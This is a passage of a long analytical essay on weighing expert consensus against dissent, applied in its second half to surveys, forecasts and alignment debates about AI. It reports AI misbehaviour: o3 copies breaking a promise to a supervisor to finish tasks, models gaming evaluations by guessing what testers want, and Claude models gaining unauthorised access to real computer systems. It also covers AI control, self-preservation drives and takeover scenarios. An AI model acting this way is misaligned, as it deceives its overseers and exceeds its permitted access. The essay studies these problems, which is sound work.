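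The American neurologist Stanley Prusiner proposed in 1982 that scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, spreads through a misfolded protein, which he called a prion. The infectious agent survived treatments that destroy genetic material, which supported his theory. But every known infectious agent had genes, and scrapie occurs in distinct strains, which genes would easily explain. An outsider in 1982 should therefore have left the question open. The theory implied that mice without the gene for the protein could not catch the disease, and in 1993 a Swiss group showed that they did not. Scientists who believed a virus was responsible could still reply that it needed the protein to enter cells, so the result favoured Prusiner but did not settle the question. Some specialists still doubted him when he won the Nobel Prize in 1997. Other researchers later made infectious prions from purified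 protein.

All these dissenters were accomplished scientists, so an outsider could not have used their credentials to decide whom to believe. Later tests were more informative. The evidence for Shechtman and Prusiner grew as other people tested their claims, while Duesberg and Pauling kept explaining away tests that went against them. But an outsider could not have seen this pattern when they first spoke up. Like any list of famous cases, these five also can't show how often dissenters are right.

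### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't use personal opinions about the subject and has to judge the experts instead, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for doing so.

| Evidence | What it can show | When feedback is poor |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether one side leaves objections unanswered | Still usable, but easy to misjudge |
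| Agreement from other experts | How many qualified people share the view | Usable if they judged at least partly independently |
| Ratings and credentials | What other experts think of each expert | Weak |
| Interests and biases | Whether someone has a reason to mislead or be misled | Usable for individuals, less so for a whole field |
| Track record | How often each has been right | Usually missing on the central question |

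Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. An ordinary person today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Novices can therefore check astronomers' predictions without learning astronomy. In a field with little experimental feedback, they may never get the chance to check the experts this way.

Credentials are also weaker evidence of expertise when there are no track records. In Goldman's account, people with visible successes can vouch for their students, who can vouch for others. If nobody at the start of the chain had a visible success, a degree mostly shows that its holder learned what the examiners believe.

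To count as partly independent in Goldman's sense, a second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the second expert agrees 80 percent of the time whether the first is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. If the second agrees 80 percent of the time when the first is right and 40 percent when the first is wrong, agreement doubles the odds that the first is right. A small group of independent critics can therefore outweigh a larger majority, but the critics' agreement with one another must meet the same condition. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS still give the explanation of the early 1980s, and *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* traces most of their answers back to Duesberg, so their agreement with him adds little evidence.

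A novice who can't follow the technical claims in a debate may still notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, but warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. Conflicts of interest are often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect.

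*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices can't settle the issue themselves, but doubts that judging the experts will reliably leave them with a better justified view. That worry is reasonable when two experts are evenly matched, but it has less force when one side has committed to a test that could count against its theory.

### Signs that a dissenter deserves attention

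The most useful sign is a risky test that the dissenter names in advance. Take a dissenter whose theory has a 1 percent chance of being true, and a test that the theory will pass 80 percent of the time if it is true and 4 percent if it is false. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 20:

(1/99) × 20 = 20/99, or about 17 percent

A dissenter who passes the test is still probably wrong. Among 1,000 such dissenters, about 10 would be right and 8 of those would pass, but so would about 40 of the 990 who were wrong. Passing a second, independent test of the same strength would raise the probability that the dissenter is right to 80 percent.

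Naming the test in advance matters because a dissenter with a false theory who tries ten such tests has a 34 percent chance of passing at least one, and can report only the best result. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 3, and the probability that the theory is true ends near 3 percent. Friedman and Phelps, by contrast, made their prediction in advance, describing how the Phillips curve would shift before it shifted.

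Another sign is whether the dissenter can state the majority's case accurately. Readers can check this by asking a member of the majority whether the summary is fair. Someone who fails has probably not dealt with the best evidence on the other side. Passing means less, since a person can understand an argument and still reject it for bad reasons.

An objection also deserves more weight if several people reached it separately, as Friedman and Phelps did. The mathematician J. S. Griffith had suggested in 1967, long before Prusiner's paper, that a protein alone might transmit scrapie. But critics can share a mistake too, so it matters whether they started from different evidence.

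A dissenter may also have a record on related questions with known answers. Being right about one part of a subject doesn't guarantee being right about the rest. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about the dates and the forces involved. Success in a different field is weaker evidence still, and Pauling's work in chemistry showed little about how well he could judge clinical trials. A record is most useful if someone has scored all of it, including the failures.

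### Cooke's method of weighting experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to produce such a record when none exists. Before answering the main questions, each expert answers about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert usually gives three values, which they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the two scores calculated from these answers.

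The accuracy score measures calibration as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. In a simplified version that counts only misses, a calibrated expert who gives 90 percent ranges for ten questions should miss about one answer. Such an expert would miss two or more 26 percent of the time, so two misses are no cause for concern, but would miss seven or more only about once in 110,000 times. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, which prevents experts from doing well by giving ranges so wide that they can't miss.

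The method multiplies the two scores and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a threshold. Three invented experts show the effect:

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% |
| B | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 43% |
| C | 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0.00003 | 0% |

Expert C sounds the most precise but is wrong far too often. Accuracy affects an expert's weight more than precision does because accuracy scores commonly vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel. Fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. In 12 of those studies, the best-scoring combination was a single expert's answers, so the method can give all the weight to one dissenter.

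To test whether the weights reflected more than luck, Colson and Cooke calculated them from 80 percent of the test questions and scored the panels on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the weights made no difference. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the comparison to 49 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020) and found an advantage in 42. The weighted panels were somewhat less accurate on the questions not used to set the weights, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but they gave much more informative ranges.

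Earlier checks had mixed results. Robert Clemen found an advantage in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Two other researchers found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. These checks removed one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke argue is unfair to the method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, but if we remove one tail, the first appears four times as credible, and the weighted panel gives the missing tail a 32 percent chance instead of 50.

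Weighting experts by performance may matter less than getting them to state their uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle values gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. These figures imply that errors were about 13 percent larger with equal weights than with performance weights.

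A more serious objection is that an advantage on test questions may not carry over to the questions of interest, which usually have no known answers. These comparisons can't answer it because they use some test questions to predict performance on others. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue that Clemen had raised. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* used test questions about past changes in food prices and target questions about future ones. An expert could know the past well and still misjudge the effects of a new trade border. The weather forecasters in St. Louis had a similar problem when they moved from forecasting rain at one point to forecasting rain anywhere in an area.

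A good score is still some evidence that an expert gives honest ranges, and that habit probably carries over to new questions better than knowledge of particular facts does. The score deserves less weight the more the new question differs from the test questions, and very little if none of them involves the assumption in dispute.

### Protecting dissent and paying for it

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true or false. If it is true, people lose the chance to correct an error. Often it is partly true and includes something the majority has missed. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view. Mill thought we can trust a belief only if critics have been free to refute it. This applies especially in fields with few experiments, where critics are the main check on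 error.

Mill's argument is much weaker for critics who would object whatever the evidence showed. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for research and publicity to make the link between smoking and lung cancer look uncertain. They could do this using only honest results. If 50 small studies each have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real harm, about 10 will miss it, and a company can publicise only those. People a company pays to object are almost as likely to do so when the consensus is right as when it is wrong, so their objections are little evidence either way, but they take up researchers' time and can delay action for years. Banning such dissent would also silence people like Shechtman, so it is better to require critics to disclose who pays them and to publish all their results.

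A funder can have good reason to pay for a dissenter's research without believing the theory. Suppose a test costs $1 million, the theory has a 1 percent chance of being true, the test would detect it 80 percent of the time if so, and the discovery would be worth $500 million. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 million, or $4 million, so a funder who is 99 percent sure that the dissenter is wrong should still pay. Many other ideas also have a 1 percent chance of being true, so the funder should prefer cheap, decisive tests. In 1989 a US government panel found the evidence for cold fusion unconvincing and opposed a special programme, but it supported modest funding for careful experiments.

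South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki, by contrast, took Duesberg's theory seriously enough to resist HIV drugs, and researchers later estimated that the delay caused more than 300,000 deaths. A government that gave Duesberg even a 17 percent chance of being right could have paid for another study like the one in Vancouver while supplying the drugs to everyone who needed them.

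## What AI and alignment researchers believe, and how their forecasts have fared

Duesberg dissented from a view that nearly every AIDS researcher held, but in AI it is harder to say who the dissenters are. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a 99 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both figures to show how far apart prominent researchers are. We have to find out whether there is a consensus about AI before asking how much weight it deserves.

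### Surveys of AI researchers

In the autumn of 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues answered what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The median date they gave for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. For the full automation of labour, the 2023 median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of that 69-year gap to the time it takes to put machines to work, but they also note that framing the same question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey's organisers warned that their respondents were experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

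Field reports that roughly 40 percent of the respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. Neither side can claim a consensus from this result, and the answers are now three years old.

In a newer survey, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is a consensus by most definitions, but the claim is weak. 43 percent also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements, assuming the same people answered both. The two answers can be compatible, because a risk can be real and also exaggerated. But an official who heard only the 77 percent figure would think these researchers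 were much more alarmed than they are.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster think of AI as a tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the other think of advanced AI as an agent that may resist control and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 35 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, and 51 percent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge.

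The respondents who worried least also knew the least about the arguments. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That may help, but the correlation could also arise because people who already find the danger plausible go on to read about it. Knowing the term is also a poor test of judgement, since people can learn a field's vocabulary without becoming better informed about the future.

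Safety researchers answered very differently from everyone else in this survey. Asked whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

### Surveys of alignment researchers

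Alignment researchers agree more about whether their field is on track. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 of them, who generally thought that research was not on track to solve alignment and doubted that existing projects covered the range of plausible approaches. AE Studio, which ran the survey, pursues neglected approaches to alignment, so the result suited the company. But the question was simple, and others have since received similar answers.

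Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how the rest of the community would answer. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favoured. But most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, within five years, and wrongly believed that the community did. They also wrongly predicted that their colleagues would see work on alignment as incompatible with work on making AI more capable. A journalist who asks a few insiders what the field thinks could therefore get a confident but mistaken answer, even if they all answer honestly.

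In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting of people who work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Although these people belong to one community and have access to the same arguments, their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent.

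Part of the spread comes from the wording. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent but thought disempowerment much more likely. Another would not call it disempowerment if people as they exist today were gone but human preferences still shaped the future. Definitions don't explain all of the spread, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risks.

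In memos written for the summit, attendees broadly accepted that current safety frameworks and evaluations are necessary but insufficient, and that voluntary commitments need independent oversight. They disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models and that the problem could be solvable. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable ones. They also disagreed about whether having AI systems do the alignment research is a real plan or only a hope.

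Respondents' views of the danger did not determine what they wanted done about it. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less of the community's resources on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, but 73 percent wanted more spent on the risk of people using AI to seize power. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI.

The most detailed questions come from polls that Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) ran in mid-2026. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84 percent of voters on a public forum agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's inner workings. But a panel of 14 researchers who answered privately was almost evenly divided, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. Some of them said it would depend on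 how developers trained the model. The panel was probably better placed to judge the claim than the forum's voters, although CaML had chosen several of the panel's members for their interest in animals or in risks of extreme suffering.

Optimists and pessimists about alignment could also give the same answer in these polls. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026) whether robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. Brazilek explained in a reply that people should disagree if they thought later training was enough, and also if they thought alignment needed an entirely new paradigm. A reader of CaML's second set of questions complained that their own answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions.

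The surveys are therefore evidence that people who work on AI safety agree that current methods and safeguards are not good enough for much more capable systems, but not that they agree on how hard alignment is or how likely it is to fail.

### The choice of respondents

Even the consensus on safeguards comes from overlapping samples. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their respondents through LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, and the summit's organisers chose the guests. One critic wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos by prominent members of the group, polled them, and presented the answers as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

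The organisers replied that an event about existential risk will naturally attract people who worry about it, and that their report had said so. They added that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading them. This is a fair answer to the concern about the memos, but not to the one about the invitations, since someone who thinks AI poses little danger is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety.

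The choice of respondents seems to affect forecasts of AI timelines as much as forecasts of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes superforecasters, who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

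| Respondents | Date of survey | What AI must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI authors | Autumn 2023 | Outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Automate over 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Beat top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |

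(The LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80 percent likely.) Several summit attendees said that including physical jobs had pushed their dates later, yet LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and its experts' median was still 17 years later than the summit's. The definitions differ in other ways, but the gap probably exists mainly because the two groups hold different beliefs. LEAP's experts were also fairly hopeful, and 57.5 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

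Surveys of the wider field of AI researchers have the opposite problem. Many respondents have not studied the arguments about alignment, and most earn their living by making AI more capable, which gives them a reason to believe AI is safe. None of these surveys reports separately on people who know the arguments but have no career or cause at stake.

### Forecasts from 2016 to 2025

Forecasts of AI progress can be scored within a few years, unlike opinions about extinction. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked researchers' forecasts of short-term milestones from a 2016 survey, the first in the series that includes the 2023 survey. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better. Someone who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have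 scored 0.25.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters tended to overestimate the pace of AI progress.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests.

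| Test | Probability that specialists gave the actual result | Probability that superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the specialists' forecasts would fit the results 65 times as well as the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If we treat them as one question asked four times, the ratio falls to the fourth root of 65, or about 3.

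The specialists' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Climate technology specialists expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists in both fields predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Over all the questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Like Tetlock's political experts, individual participants failed to beat simple rules such as extending the current trend.

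### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from LEAP, a panel of experts that began in the summer of 2025. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, and the rest came from each person's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

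Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI also seems to have solved an open problem about the equations of fluid flow in September. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. That median was about 30 years ahead, and it was about 28 years too late. Todd, a LEAP panellist, had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

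The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at practical tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes 80 percent of the time, in hours of a human expert's work. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and LEAP's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

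The panellists have raised their forecasts in response. LEAP uses a scale of technological importance, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, close to where the experts' average had been nine months earlier.

Even a well-run panel's forecasts can be misreported. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what other panellists would later say about the speed of AI progress, but it first presented the answers as the panellists' own probabilities. It corrected the results after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

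Forecasters who worry about AI safety did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people recruited through a newsletter and social media around the start of 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were too high on one programming test (88 percent, when the best model reached 80.9) and too low on a test of hacking skills (62 percent, compared with 82). They expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

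The best-known forecast that proved too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed the scenario they had co-written and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75 percent, a figure they would have reached from the start had they averaged the same predictions differently. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

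| Group | Typical error on recent AI progress |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Much too slow: gave about 10% on average to four results that occurred |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Too slow: gave about 25% to the same results |
| AI researchers in general | Decades too slow on mathematics |
| Safety-minded forecasters | Close on most benchmarks, too slow by half on revenue |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Too fast: progress ran at 65 to 75% of the predicted pace |

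Todd adds that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output and employment. The ranking in the table may partly reflect forecasters' fixed habits, since someone who always expects fast progress will look perceptive in a fast period, and this one has lasted only a few years.

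### The forecasts of November 2026

The *AI 2027* group, now called the AI Futures Project, revises its forecasts every few months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was new data from METR. Another was that the latest Claude model had impressed Kokotajlo, who cut his estimate of the time horizon such a system would need from three years to one. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little.

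Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

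Others changed their views at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz notes that there are also many sceptics.

These forecasts were responses to the same METR report, so an outsider shouldn't count them as several independent warnings. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2, and much of the reason for the new dates would disappear. If the estimate is right, however, the forecasters were right to change their minds together, just as geologists were after the *Eltanin* profile. The first of the new forecasts will be tested within about a year.

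### From capabilities to alignment

People who foresaw fast progress in AI deserve some credit when they assess its dangers, because fast progress leaves less time to solve alignment. Still, a good record on capabilities is only indirect evidence about alignment. Someone can predict next year's test scores by extending a trend, but no such trend shows whether a method that works on today's models will work on a system more capable than the people who built it.

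For illustration, suppose 70 percent of forecasters who are right about alignment also predict capabilities well, and 60 percent of those who are wrong about alignment do too. A good record on capabilities then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which raises the probability that a forecaster is right about alignment from 50 percent to only about 54 percent.

The true ratio is unknown, but the available data don't suggest that it is large. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, though this was a weak test because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected them later. Since a year of results didn't distinguish those two groups, it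 is unlikely to distinguish optimists from pessimists about alignment.

The institute also ran a study in which people concerned about AI and sceptics looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group changed its estimate much during the discussions. By their own estimates, learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by roughly one point.

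## How much weight to give consensus and dissent on alignment questions

Alignment researchers get answers to some of their questions, a few within weeks, so how much weight their agreement deserves depends on the question.

### What researchers can find out, and when

Experiments can answer the questions that concern how current models behave. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether OpenAI's o3 model had learned to pursue high scores from its grader, the automatic process that evaluates a model's attempts during training. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues high scores behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, so watching the model isn't enough to tell which it is.

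A team from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained one copy of o3 on invented memos and articles in which the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. A second copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finished tasks. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

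Anyone with access to a model can repeat this, and the team had first tried the method on models trained to please a known party, where it identified the right one. If 80 of 100 specialists accepted the result, their agreement would deserve a good deal of weight. But these versions of o3 had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how a released model behaves. Tests of current models can also mislead. When a prompt stated what the grader preferred, some models treated the statement as a trap and did what they predicted a tester would want to see. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of nearly 200 people, lists other weak tests, such as benchmarks on which models now outperform the experts who grade them.

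Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to increase in future models. Companies are doing more of the training that seems to produce it, newer models have more situational awareness, and training has nothing to penalise when a model correctly anticipates the grader. This forecast is an extrapolation, but researchers can test it on the next few models and so build up a record on forecasts of this kind. They have no record for systems more capable than the people checking them. The tests may also be getting harder to interpret, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

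Conceptual claims about goals and agency get even less feedback. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a misconfigured test environment gave them access to the internet. According to a list of criticisms reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company told Congress that incidents of this sort reflected the misconfiguration and not misaligned goals, and later walked the statement back. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. More data on what the models did might not settle which description is better, because people disagree about what would count as a goal. Højmark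 and colleagues avoid the problem by defining reward-seeking to cover both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim, since the two look the same under supervision.

A last group of questions might be answered only by a disaster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers a model with a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and claims that the company's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Staff can practice with models they have deliberately misaligned, but the real test requires a model that has fooled them. If the safeguards failed, there might be no second attempt. Experts who agree on such a claim must be relying on their beliefs about easier questions.

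### Fixing problems step by step

Many people who build AI expect serious problems to appear first in weaker models, where developers can fix them. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, defended a version of this view in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022). He proposed that researchers align a system just capable enough to do alignment research, check its work, and use it to help align its successor, rather than align a superintelligence directly. He argued that checking work is generally easier than producing it, as most computer scientists believe is true of problems in NP. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) similarly holds that safety methods are hard to plan in advance and need repeated trials, though it allows that the problem may be unsolvable.

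Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject this approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can survive their mistakes and learn from them as long as AI systems can't overpower humanity, but that once systems can, a single mistake may be the last. By then, developers will have tested their methods only on systems that couldn't take over. The book compares the task to launching a space probe. Engineers test probes on the ground for years and still lose some, because conditions in space are different and nobody can fly out to repair them.

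In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano accepted that developers have to succeed on the first attempt that matters, but he denied that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. This narrows the dispute to how many dangerous problems show up early. Suppose there are 20, each with an independent 90 percent chance of appearing in models too weak to do lasting harm. The chance that all 20 appear in those models is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, the chance that all 20 appear rises to about 82 percent. These figures don't estimate the chance of disaster, because a problem that appears late may not be fatal. But someone could be right that nearly all problems appear early and still miss one that matters.

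The incidents of 2026 partly support both views. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in the documents it publishes with new models, so they did appear early. But the company had not fixed them by the time Claude got into other people's computers. According to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI and Anthropic then reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. The heads of leading AI companies also called for slower development, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Fixing problems step by step works only if developers finish each fix before they take the next step.

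Good behaviour in current models doesn't settle the dispute either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale, on which alignment might be about as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme or settling P versus NP. Steam engine makers could learn from explosions, but in Hubinger's view the hardest parts of alignment, such as supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, have mostly not arrived yet. Since his employer's strategy depends on solving them, his worry is probably better evidence than a competitor's would be.

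### Wentworth and Carlsmith on the choice of research

The independent researcher John Wentworth thinks most of the field is working on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares it to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because it is too dark where he dropped them. He argues that experiments on current models produce visible results, which attract money and newcomers, who then do more such experiments. If he is right, a large majority in favor of the current research agenda partly reflects who gets hired, as in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth adds that work on containing scheming AIs overlooks a more likely disaster, in which early AI systems that aren't scheming could give people an alignment plan that looks right but is wrong.

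Those who favour experiments reply that theorists working without them have produced little that anyone can check, and that containment gives researchers more time. They can also point out that theorists worried about reward-seeking before Højmark and colleagues measured it. This example is a good answer to the charge that experiments never address the hard problems, but it doesn't show that most experiments do, and nobody has counted how many do.

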